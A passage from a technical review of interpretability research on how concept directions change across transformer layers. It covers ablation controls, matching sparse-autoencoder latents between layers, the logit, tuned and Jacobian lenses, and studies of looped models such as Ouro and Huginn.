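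Ablating at the handoff layer worked better than ablating at the peak in 69% of pairs, and in a majority of concepts for 21 of the 29 models. But the handoff layer is nearly always deeper than the peak, and a later ablation leaves the network fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Handoff layers should therefore be compared with other layers at a similar depth.

| Handoff layers compared with | Pairs won by handoff layers |
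|---|---|
| The separation peak in each zone | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| One depth-matched layer for each zone | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| Random windows of the same width (13 models) | 169 of 221 (76.5%) |

The 94.5% is misleading because one arm ablated 2.57 layers on average and the other only one. With equal numbers of layers at similar depths, the advantage disappears ($p = 0.456$ across models). The match is imperfect because a zone that ends at the final layer has no later layer to compare with, so in 453 of the 493 pairs at least one comparison layer came from inside a zone. If settling mattered much, this should have favoured the handoff layers, but they did better in only 54.5% of those pairs. After leaving out four models with known measurement problems, the overall rate rises to 61.2%, but only one of eight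 reasonable ways of running the test gives a significant result. Probing later in the network helps, but probing exactly where the direction settles seems to add little or nothing.

Comparing against the random windows does not isolate the effect of settling either, because they differ in depth as well as position. In three of the 13 models, the handoff layers did not outperform the random windows for most concepts.

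Another control replaced the concept direction with random ones. Ablating the concept direction at the handoff layer removed 66.3% of the separation on average, against 0.07% for a random direction, and it removed more than any of the ten random directions in all 472 pairs tested. This test is easy to pass because a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has an expected squared overlap of only $1/d$ with any given direction, or about 0.02% when $d$ is 4,096. The result does show that the concept direction accounts for much of the separation, but about a third remained after ablation. Henry also measured only the geometry at the final layer and has not tested whether ablation changes what the models write.

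In three models, Henry ablated every possible combination of a concept's zones. The deepest zone was the most effective single zone to ablate in 40 of 42 cases, as expected if depth determines how effective an ablation is. Ablating only the shallower zones still reduced the separation at the deepest one in 37 of the 42 cases, so a later zone's representation of the concept depends at least partly on earlier zones.

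### How much weight the study can bear

The difference in means captures some concepts imperfectly. Henry compared it with logistic regression, a standard supervised probe, at the same layers of six models. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference in means. Nearly all of the gap came from a minority of cases, especially for deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. For the last three, a linear probe could recover the concept almost perfectly, but the difference in means missed part of it. The difference in means can therefore change direction between layers even if the best available readout does not, particularly for these concepts.

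Human raters also found that, for moral valence, causation and deception, many of the paragraphs that were supposed to lack the concept expressed its opposite. The directions for these concepts therefore run between opposites, such as honest and deceptive. Leaving out these three concepts does not change the 69.2%.

Henry, an independent researcher, is the sole author and also wrote the companion papers that define the zones and supply part of the validation. The results do not cover chat models or models above 14 billion parameters. They have also changed considerably between versions. In the first version, the mean cosine was 0.233 across a zone and 0.942 just after it. That version also reported that models with different attention designs behaved differently, but the difference disappeared in the larger sample. It gave the settling point a large advantage over other layers at the same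 depth, which the corrected control reversed. For one small Pythia model, the share of concepts that favoured the handoff layer fell from 59% to 29% when it was remeasured with the same number of pairs, and Henry cannot explain why. The broad finding that directions turn a lot is much more secure than any result for a single model.

### Matching latents between layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can track thousands of features at once. Each layer's SAE orders its latents differently, so researchers have to match them between layers by their activity or their weights.

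In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in neighbouring layers by their activity. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, using an SAE with 24,576 latents at each layer. For every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two activations over all tokens. A latent "passes through" if some latent in the next layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more. One latent for the word "panic" passed through six layers in a row, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and 80% did in the later layers.

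Some of the new latents looked like combinations of old ones. Balcells and colleagues searched for these with two measures, necessity (how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is) and sufficiency (how often the later one is active when the earlier one is). For example, a layer-2 latent for Estonia resembled a logical AND, because it was active almost only when two layer-1 latents were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia. A layer-1 latent for "Life" resembled an OR, because either of two narrower latents at layer 0 was enough to activate it. Other latents became more specialised. One at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court.

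These are correlations, and two latents could be active together for unrelated reasons. Balcells and colleagues therefore set some of the earlier latents to zero and measured the change in the later ones. The change was larger on average for more strongly correlated pairs, but the relationship was weak. They had also tried comparing latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, but dropped this after unpromising early results.

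Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents by their weights, which requires no text at all. They looked for the one-to-one pairing that makes the weights of paired latents as similar as possible. For the decoders of layers $A$ and $B$, this means choosing a reordering $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\|W^{(A)}_{dec,\,i} - W^{(B)}_{dec,\,\pi(i)}\right\|^2.$$

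Balagansky and colleagues included the encoder weights in the same way. Activations grow longer from layer to layer, which complicates the comparison. In the SAEs they used, each latent stays at zero below a threshold $\theta_i$, and these thresholds grow along with the activations. They multiplied each decoder direction by its threshold and divided the encoder weights by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives the decoder directions realistic lengths. This rescaling improved the matches.

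The method was applied to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using a language model to assess whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. For matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Over short distances, chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked nearly as well as matching two layers directly, but over long distances it worked worse.

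Balagansky and colleagues also tested skipping a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, used the matches to reorder the latents, and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this barely harmed the model's predictions. But at best it worked about as well as reconstructing the earlier activation and passing it on unchanged, so the test mainly shows that one layer changes the residual stream only a little.

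The two studies found the fewest matches at different depths, in the later layers of GPT-2 Small and the early layers of Gemma 2. They also used different SAEs and matching criteria, and a correlation of 0.95 is a far stricter requirement than similar descriptions, so the disagreement may have little to do with the networks themselves.

A third method traces where each latent comes from. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compared decoder directions from SAEs trained on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If a latent after a layer closely matches one in the residual stream before that layer, the layer has probably passed it along. If the closest match is in the MLP's output, the MLP has probably introduced it. Linking these matches across layers gives a "flow graph" that shows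 where features first appear, propagate or disappear.

Similar directions sometimes have similar effects. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) follows one latent at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that has close matches in neighbouring layers. Adding its direction at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28, but this was a single latent chosen for its strong effect. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) tests links more systematically, using cosine similarity as a baseline. It looks for pairs of latents, one in the stream and one in the MLP's output, that together lead to a third latent after the layer. It then removes the MLP latent's contribution and accepts the link only if the third latent changes by at least two standard deviations.

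### How matching errors can look like change

As with the blue square, two SAEs can divide up the same concepts differently even if the network represents them identically. Suppose a latent for "evidence" is active on 1,000 tokens at one layer. The next layer's SAE has two latents instead, one active on the 700 tokens about courts and the other on the 300 about science. If all the activations are equally strong and the latents are rare, their correlations with the original latent are about $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. By the 0.95 criterion, one feature has disappeared and two have appeared. To pass, a single new latent would have to cover more than 90% of the original tokens.

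This kind of splitting is common. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared SAE latents with probe directions for the same concepts and found that several latents could lie close to one probe, including some that standard selection methods ranked low. A one-to-one matching can link only one of these latents to the original, and it must match every leftover latent to something else, even if the match is poor. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one.

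The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by judging whether random pairs of latent descriptions meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and they were sometimes wrong. For example, it described one latent as about padding or cushioning when the latent responded to the words "pad" and "pads". A latent for long number sequences and one for phone numbers in the next layer had a correlation of 0.82, which counts as no match, although the two are evidently related.

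Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that had disappeared were still present in the part of the activation that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. They projected this error onto the old latents' directions and found no sign of the missing features. But this check cannot detect a feature that the next SAE reconstructs through several other latents. The researchers suggest that the missing features may have split or merged.

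The SAEs are probably also part of the reason matching failed in Gemma's early layers. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to uneven sparsity. The SAEs for the first five layers had between 59 and 141 latents active on an average token, compared with 68 to 83 in the next twenty layers. When they substituted SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations much better. But uneven sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because matching also failed in layers 5 to 9, where the SAEs were already about as even as the later ones. Early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare. The matched latents in the early layers still tended to be active together to some extent.

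A useful baseline, similar to Henry's split-half test, would be to train two SAEs on the same layer and match their latents. Any failures to match would have to come from the SAEs or the matching method. Neither Balcells and colleagues nor Balagansky and colleagues report such a baseline. Without one, the share of unmatched latents is best read as an upper limit on how much the network's own features change, and even that holds only if few of the accepted matches are false.

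### How a probe's score builds up

Matching latents in pairs does not show which of them produce a concept direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the scores of difference-in-means probes back through the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The probes cover toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning.

They replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce what the MLPs write. It encodes the input to each layer's MLP into latents $z_\ell$, and each latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one:

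$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell\to\ell'} z_\ell + b_{dec}^{\ell'}.$$

For a given prompt, they then held the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model fixed. The rest is linear, so they could divide the probe's score among the latents that contributed to it. This produced a graph of latents and the paths between them, and they kept only the most influential parts.

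Palit and colleagues define a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. They distinguish it from the layer where a probe is most accurate, because a probe may succeed at a layer that merely retains information from earlier layers. For example, a probe could detect toxicity from the early layers on, and two latents in the first layer carried most of the predictive signal. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and sanity, and the other to slurs and strong expletives. The signal began as recognition of particular words, and later layers greatly amplified it.

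Ablating the latents in the graphs confirmed that they affect the score. Removing the latents that contributed only to Gemma's toxicity score, and not to its next word, cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word always changed that word but left the average score at 101.8. The two effects were harder to separate for truthfulness, where removing the latents that contributed only to the score reduced it from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the next word a quarter of the time. In Llama, the same ablation had almost no effect on truthfulness.

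Some latents that contribute to a probe have little to do with its concept. The most informative latent for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. If such a latent's contribution changes between layers, the probe direction can move even if the representation of sentiment stays the same.

Palit and colleagues also measured the overlap between the graphs for neighbouring layers, dividing the number of latents in both graphs by the number in either. The overlap was low in the first layers, reached about 0.9 by layers 8 to 12, and stayed there. If every layer added the same number of latents and none dropped out, going from nine layers to ten would give an overlap of exactly 0.9. This suggests that the network keeps using nearly all of the earlier latents, although the result comes from one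 representative prompt per concept.

A concept's direction can change across layers even when the same latents support it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent has one encoder but a separate decoder vector for every later layer it writes to, so the same latent can push the residual stream in a different direction at layer 10 than at layer 20.

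## Reading intermediate states with a fixed decoder

Every language model contains a decoder for its own activations. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same decoder to an earlier layer. If sensible words come out, the earlier layer uses the output layer's coordinates, at least for those words. This method does not fit a new direction at each layer, so refitting cannot explain a successful reading.

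### The logit lens

This technique is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist tried on GPT-2 in 2020:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right).$$

The activation at the last layer is $h_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lens sets these additions to zero. The lens therefore assumes that a concept at layer $\ell$ already lies along the direction it will have at the output, an assumption that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states explicitly.

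In GPT-2, the readings converge fairly steadily on the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works much less well in other models. On an example text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. Averaged over a large sample of text, the lens also gave some tokens more probability than the final layer does. This bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

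A fixed decoder can fail to read information that is present. For example, a network could rotate its residual stream at every layer and undo the rotations just before the output. Its predictions would not change, and a probe fitted to any one layer would still work, but the logit lens would return nonsense everywhere except at the end.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for such changes by fitting one map for each layer:

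$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The offset $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates. In the earlier two-class example, $b_\ell$ corrects a shift and $A_\ell$ corrects a turn. Training starts from the identity map and minimises the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's prediction, correct or not, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

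The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tried, and it was much less biased. When they ablated the directions that most affected the lens's output, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately.

The improvement from fitting $A_\ell$ suggests that representations change with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. To test this more directly, they compared the covariance matrices of the activations, which describe how the coordinates vary together, at every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. After they removed these coordinates, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. Covariance describes the activations as a whole, so this comparison cannot identify which concepts moved.

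They then applied the map fitted at one layer to another. The transfer penalty is the increase in prediction error relative to the layer where the map was fitted. It was usually small for nearby layers and grew with distance. It was also larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of $-0.78$ between similarity and penalty). Penalties were larger when a map was transferred from a layer with the outlier coordinates to one without them than in the opposite direction. The test measures whether a readout transfers on average over all next-token predictions, so a small penalty could hide a rare concept whose direction has changed a lot.

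The tuned lens has a different weakness when the model must compute an intermediate step that it doesn't output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* relays the objection that the lens learns correlations and tends to skip ahead to the final answer. For example, if a question asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, a lens trained to predict the output could learn that activations about boots and currency usually precede "lira", and show "lira" at a layer where the network has only computed "Italy". A 2026 successor uses both the tuned lens and the logit lens as baselines, although researchers still use the logit lens widely on looped models.

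### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026. Their method takes the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ and asks how a tiny change to it would change the final-layer activations at that position and every later one. The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Averaging these matrices gives one matrix per layer, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, define in effect as

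$$J_\ell = \mathrm{mean}\left(\partial h_{L,t'} \,/\, \partial h_{\ell,t}\right),$$

where $L$ is the last layer and the mean runs over many texts and all pairs of positions with $t'$ at or after $t$. The lens multiplies the activation by this matrix and then decodes it as before:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

*REVEAL* (2026) reports that the published code sums over the later positions $t'$ and averages only over starting positions and texts. The formula reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity.

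The lens also gives every token a direction at every layer. If $u$ is the token's row in $W_U$, its score before normalisation is $u^\top J_\ell h_\ell$, so the direction for reading it is $J_\ell^\top u$. This is the probe law from the section on turned directions, applied backwards from the output. This vector is also the gradient of the score, so adding it to the activation raises the score more than adding any other vector of the same length. Researchers use it for steering as well as reading.

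Yan and colleagues worked out what the averaged matrix approximates. Let $f$ be the function that takes $h_\ell$ to the average of the present and future final activations. If $h_\ell$ has a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h_\ell)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h_\ell), h_\ell)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

which is exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h_\ell)$ from $h_\ell$. The result narrows the contrast with the tuned lens. Under this assumption, averaging causal effects and fitting a regression give the same matrix, and the main remaining difference is that the Jacobian lens predicts average future activations, while the tuned lens predicts the next token.

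Real networks depart from this ideal because they are nonlinear and their activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B both errors grew with a layer's distance from the output, which may be why the lens fails in early layers. Barez and colleagues report that the decoded concepts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which they collapse towards the model's output.

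Averaging can also erase information that each Jacobian preserves. If the later layers map a direction to $+u$ on half of the prompts and to $-u$ on the other half, the average is zero. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect, especially pairs that were close together or included one of a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it much better at reading intermediate concepts.

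### Looped models as a natural experiment

A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so if a concept looks different at layer 20 on the second pass than on the first, the change must come from the incoming state.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied two looped models. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two input layers, a core of four layers that repeats as often as the user chooses, and two output layers called the coda. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times. Before each repeat, Huginn feeds the output of its input layers into the core again. Ouro's training applies the decoder after every loop and scores all four predictions, while Huginn's scores only the prediction after the coda. Wang and Reid compared both models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model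 with 64 layers.

Some looped models repeat a whole stack of layers, but Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model, runs each layer twice before moving to the next. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues argue that this suits shared weights better because the two uses of a layer then receive more similar inputs.

Wang and Reid treated each layer application as a separate layer and fitted Jacobian lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Their first lens for Ouro mapped every layer to the final output and showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop on, so their earlier absence was due to the first lens.

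### Ouro rewrites its concepts at every loop boundary

A fitted lens is hardly necessary at the end of each loop in Ouro. The plain logit lens's top token matched the model's final top token for 60% to 92% of tokens. Its KL divergence from the final prediction fell from 1.7 nats after the first loop to 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third, when it was nearly calibrated. Readability in Ouro does not just increase with depth, since agreement one layer before the final output was only 71%, lower than at the end of the third loop, 47 layers earlier.

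In the middle of a loop, the logit lens matched the model's actual next token at only 1% to 7% of positions, but concepts were still readable with the Jacobian lens for that loop. On the riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "boots" and "footwear" were readable in the middle layers of the first loop, and "Italy" was readable in those of the second and stayed readable in the third and fourth loops.

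Wang and Reid used this riddle to test whether a linear map can carry "Italy" from one loop to the next. They chose starting and target layers that both contained the concept, mapped the starting activation forward, and checked whether they could still recover "Italy" from the result. The state cosine in the table measures how well the map preserves the whole activation.

| Map | Layers apart | State cosine | "Italy" recoverable? |
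|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layer to a later one | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary preserved more of the activation than the map within Qwen, but it lost the concept. Wang and Reid explain that training makes the end of each loop decodable as words, so each loop converts its results into the output's coordinates, and the next loop converts them back, nonlinearly, into the coordinates of its middle layers. The concept survives this conversion, but no averaged linear map can track it. The table covers only one riddle, so it is weak evidence about concepts in general.

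*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller Ouro model without fitting any Jacobians. It used the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice science questions from every layer. In the later loops, accuracy started high, fell in the early layers and rose again towards the end. This suggests that the early layers move the state out of the output's coordinates and the later layers move it back.

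A concept's coordinates change inside each loop, but they may change in much the same way each time. Wang and Reid compared lenses from different loops, giving each loop its own target. Lens matrices at equal distances from their targets had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 at unequal distances and 0.555 for random pairs. When every lens instead targeted the final output, lenses for the same layer in two different loops were no more similar than those for any other pair of layers. An activation's effect on the final answer depends on how much computation remains, so the lenses reflect the shared weights only when each loop has its own target.

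Most of Ouro's predictions are settled by the end of the third loop, since the fourth changes the top token for only about 8% of positions. Wang and Reid also cite the model's exit gate, a trained component that estimates when to stop. But the gate puts 49% of its probability on the fourth loop, which is only loosely consistent with predictions settling by the third.

### Huginn needs a different lens every two recurrences

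Each Huginn lens decodes content only one or two recurrences before its own target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens for recurrence 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at recurrences 2 and 3. The lens for recurrence 8 ranked it first at 7, the lens for 12 at 10 and 11, and the lens for 16 at 14 and 15. Someone using only the lens for recurrence 16 would conclude that the answer appeared near the end, even though it could already be decoded at recurrence 2.

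The lenses for recurrences 8 and 12 were nearly the same matrix when compared at equal distances from their targets, with a cosine of 0.9991. The cosine fell to 0.43 when Wang and Reid misaligned them by one recurrence. The direction used to read out "Tokyo" should therefore be almost identical at corresponding points of different recurrences. This is strong evidence for one feature by the readout test, and a lens fitted for one recurrence can also be used for the others. The long-range lenses fail because averaging over prompts destroys the signal, even though the concept's coordinates stay the same.

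A second test shows how much of Huginn's processing depends on the prompt. For a single prompt, the Jacobian from layer $v$ to layer $t$ is the product of the Jacobians from $v$ to an intermediate layer $w$ and from $w$ to $t$. The same holds for Jacobians averaged over prompts only if the two factors are uncorrelated across prompts. The cosine between the direct average and the product of averages was 0.94 to 1.00 at Ouro's loop ends, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 at the ends of Huginn's recurrences. Long-range lenses can therefore be built by multiplying short-range ones in Ouro but not in Huginn.

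An incomplete set of lenses can create a false trend. With four lenses, concepts seemed to accumulate over Huginn's recurrences. Wang and Reid then fitted a lens to the end of every recurrence and counted how often concepts related to a question about elephants appeared. The count stayed between 31 and 44 for eleven consecutive windows, with no steady rise, and jumped to 92 only at the coda. The apparent accumulation came from differences in how far each layer was from its lens's target.

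"Tokyo" stays readable, but Huginn evidently keeps recomputing it from the input and writing it in the same place each time, rather than simply storing it. When Wang and Reid stopped feeding the input back into the model from recurrence 8 onwards, the answer's median rank among all tokens went from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence and then to about 40,000, which is chance. When they instead replaced that input with one from a prompt that differed by one word, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when they switched at recurrence 12.

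### Edits have to follow the loops

Wang and Reid used the lens directions to replace one intermediate concept with another, then checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. In Qwen this worked in 42% of trials. In Ouro it worked in 38% when they made the replacement in loops 2, 3 and 4 together. When they made it in a single loop, it worked in 21% for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

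Editing only the second loop failed for a different reason than editing only the fourth. In the failed trials with an early edit, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by loop 4 because the later loops recomputed the original answer from the context and returned it to first place. With a late edit, the original answer was already in first place, and the edit raised the new answer only to rank 11.

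In Huginn, the edit worked in 13% of trials, though the model answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly. Editing the last window of two recurrences had the same effect as editing the last three windows, and editing only the second-to-last window worked in 3% of trials. Edits therefore worked over the same range of recurrences that the lenses could read.

Deleting one lens direction to remove a concept from Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, but deleting the ten directions that best reconstructed the activation left only six correct. Deleting ten random token directions did little harm. The later loops can apparently restore one missing direction but not everything the second loop contributes, so deleting a single direction can understate how much the loop matters.

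The models also differed in whether they could report a concept that the researchers had added. When the added concept replaced one that Huginn was already about to name, Huginn reported it in 124 of 126 cases, but it reported none of 97 unrelated concepts. Ouro ranked the added concept first in 31% of cases, and Qwen failed. Wang and Reid link Ouro's result to its training at the end of every loop, although only one of their models was trained that way.

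### Does training make a state readable?

The same caution applies to Ouro's loop boundaries. Wang and Reid attribute the loss of readable concepts there to the conversion at the end of each loop, noting that Huginn also loops but keeps its concepts readable. But the two models also differ in size, training data and whether they feed the input back, and both recompute their content. Repeating the study on a version of Ouro with further reasoning training gave similar results, which shows that the findings are stable but does not separate the possible causes.

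Results from Huginn give some indirect support to the idea that training determines readability. Its logit lens readings matched the token it went on to produce at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the recurrences, compared with at most 9% for Qwen in layers 8 to 40. Huginn is trained with a random number of recurrences, so its output layers have to work with states from many depths. Wang and Reid suggest that this makes all the states weakly readable, even without a training target at each one.

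Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, varied the training schedule while keeping the architecture fixed. The models had six blocks, each repeated before the next began, and differed only in how many passes they made during training. Kolokolov then measured their prediction loss, in nats, at other numbers of passes:

| Passes in training | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 6 passes | 8 passes |
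|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.749 | not tested |
| Random, 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
| Random, 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

Only the model that sometimes made a single pass during training gave usable predictions after one pass. This is good evidence that the training schedule determines which numbers of passes the decoder can handle. It does not quite test reading intermediate states, because running every block once differs from stopping partway through a longer computation. Another limitation is that the models had at most 110 million parameters.

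The two-pass model shows that loss can rise even when the cosine between consecutive passes is high. By the sixth pass, its loss had risen by 0.83 nats, although the direction of its residual stream had almost stopped changing, with an average cosine of 0.997 between consecutive passes. Even if all the turns after the second pass went the same way, they would add up to only about 24 degrees within a typical block, a cosine of 0.92. Small errors can compound over six blocks, and Kolokolov attributes the rise in loss to the direction settling towards a state that the output layer never received in training. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) tries to prevent such failures by restricting how the state can change between passes, so that it stays readable after any number of them.

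The states at the ends of loops are similar enough for the same output layers to decode them usefully. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) decode the state after the first loop, $h_1$, and the final state, $h_R$, into token scores $z_1$ and $z_R$. They then add a multiple of the difference to the final scores, $z' = z_R + \omega(z_R - z_1)$. This raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 61.88% to 73.33%, and improved average scores on multiple-choice tests in all four model families they tried.

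Liu and colleagues say that the loops share one representation space. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the method only requires the first prediction to be a worse version of the last. A variant that combines the states themselves, $h_R + \omega(h_R - h_1)$, is a stricter test, since subtracting two vectors makes little sense if they use different coordinates. This variant raised Huginn's score on the HumanEval programming test from 22.56% to 31.71%. Neither version conflicts with Wang and Reid's results on Ouro, because both versions use only the ends of loops.

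Average readability can hide the tokens that most affect the answer. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) tracked logit lens readings over 32 recurrences of Huginn. For most tokens, the top prediction's lead over the second grew steadily. For about 10% to 15%, many of them numbers, operators or words that begin a reasoning step, the model became confident early and then changed course. Replacing these tokens at random made 52.9% of previously correct answers to school mathematics problems wrong, compared with 31.3% for other tokens.

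### Layers within a repeated block

Some looped models reach a state that stops changing from pass to pass. Blayney and colleagues explain this with a simplified update, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be$, where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ passes and $e$ is the input, fed in again on every pass. If these are all single numbers, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, a state that starts at zero becomes $e$, then $1.5e$, then $1.75e$, and approaches $2e$. With $A = 1$, it instead grows by $e$ on every pass.

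Of four looped models run for up to 128 passes, Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly settled. Ouro, which does not feed the input back in on each pass, kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the looped block had its own stable state, so the activation moved through the same cycle on every pass. Any concept direction or probe at a given layer would then carry over between late passes, simply because the activation there hardly changes. Ouro's drift is weaker evidence about normal use, because it was trained for only four loops.

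To isolate the effect of stability, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models in which a number, $\rho$, controlled how much of the state carried over from one pass to the next. With $\rho = 0.25$, the layers kept the same attention behaviour far beyond the 16 passes seen in training. With $\rho = 1$, this behaviour drifted and predictions got worse.

Within one cycle, neighbouring layers can use very different coordinates. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn's states on simple arithmetic questions with the plain logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the model's two output layers. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits from the same activation. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda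 lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". This pattern repeated in every cycle.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to serve both the coda and the next recurrence. Wang and Reid's results only partly fit this explanation. Using the logit lens, they found that the probability of the model's next token was highest after the last core layer of each recurrence, where Lu and colleagues' readings were worst. The two studies may disagree because they used different prompts and measures.

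Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning in 67 problems that Huginn had solved. If the model solved $2 \times 3 + 1$ in steps, the intermediate result 6 should become readable before the answer 7. Instead, the intermediate result and the answer rose in rank together in the early recurrences, and the answer usually ranked higher. Hidden steps remain possible, since the model could encode the intermediate result in a form that neither lens decodes.

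### Blank readings and stale states

Sometimes a concept is unreadable because the network never needed it. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models on chains of operations with known intermediate results. One task repeatedly computes $s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod M$. If $M = 50$ and the next multiplier is 10, both $s = 3$ and $s = 8$ lead to 31, so the network can treat them as the same state. With $M = 50$, models could solve chains longer than any in training even though the logit lens recovered the early intermediate results poorly. On tasks where every intermediate value affects the answer, these values were much more readable in the successful models of one design.

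In other cases the concept may be present without affecting the output. The Jacobian lens measures influence on the output, so it maps directions that usually have none to almost zero. Wang and Reid asked the three models to keep a concept in mind without using it, and the lens readings were the same as without the request. The lens cannot distinguish a model that ignored the request from one that complied without the concept affecting its output. When they asked the models to remember lists of words, the lens recovered between 0.7 and 2.4 words on average, compared with about 25 in Gurnee and colleagues' original study. Scoring the same activations another way roughly doubled Wang and Reid's averages, so these reflect what the method can detect more than what the models remember.

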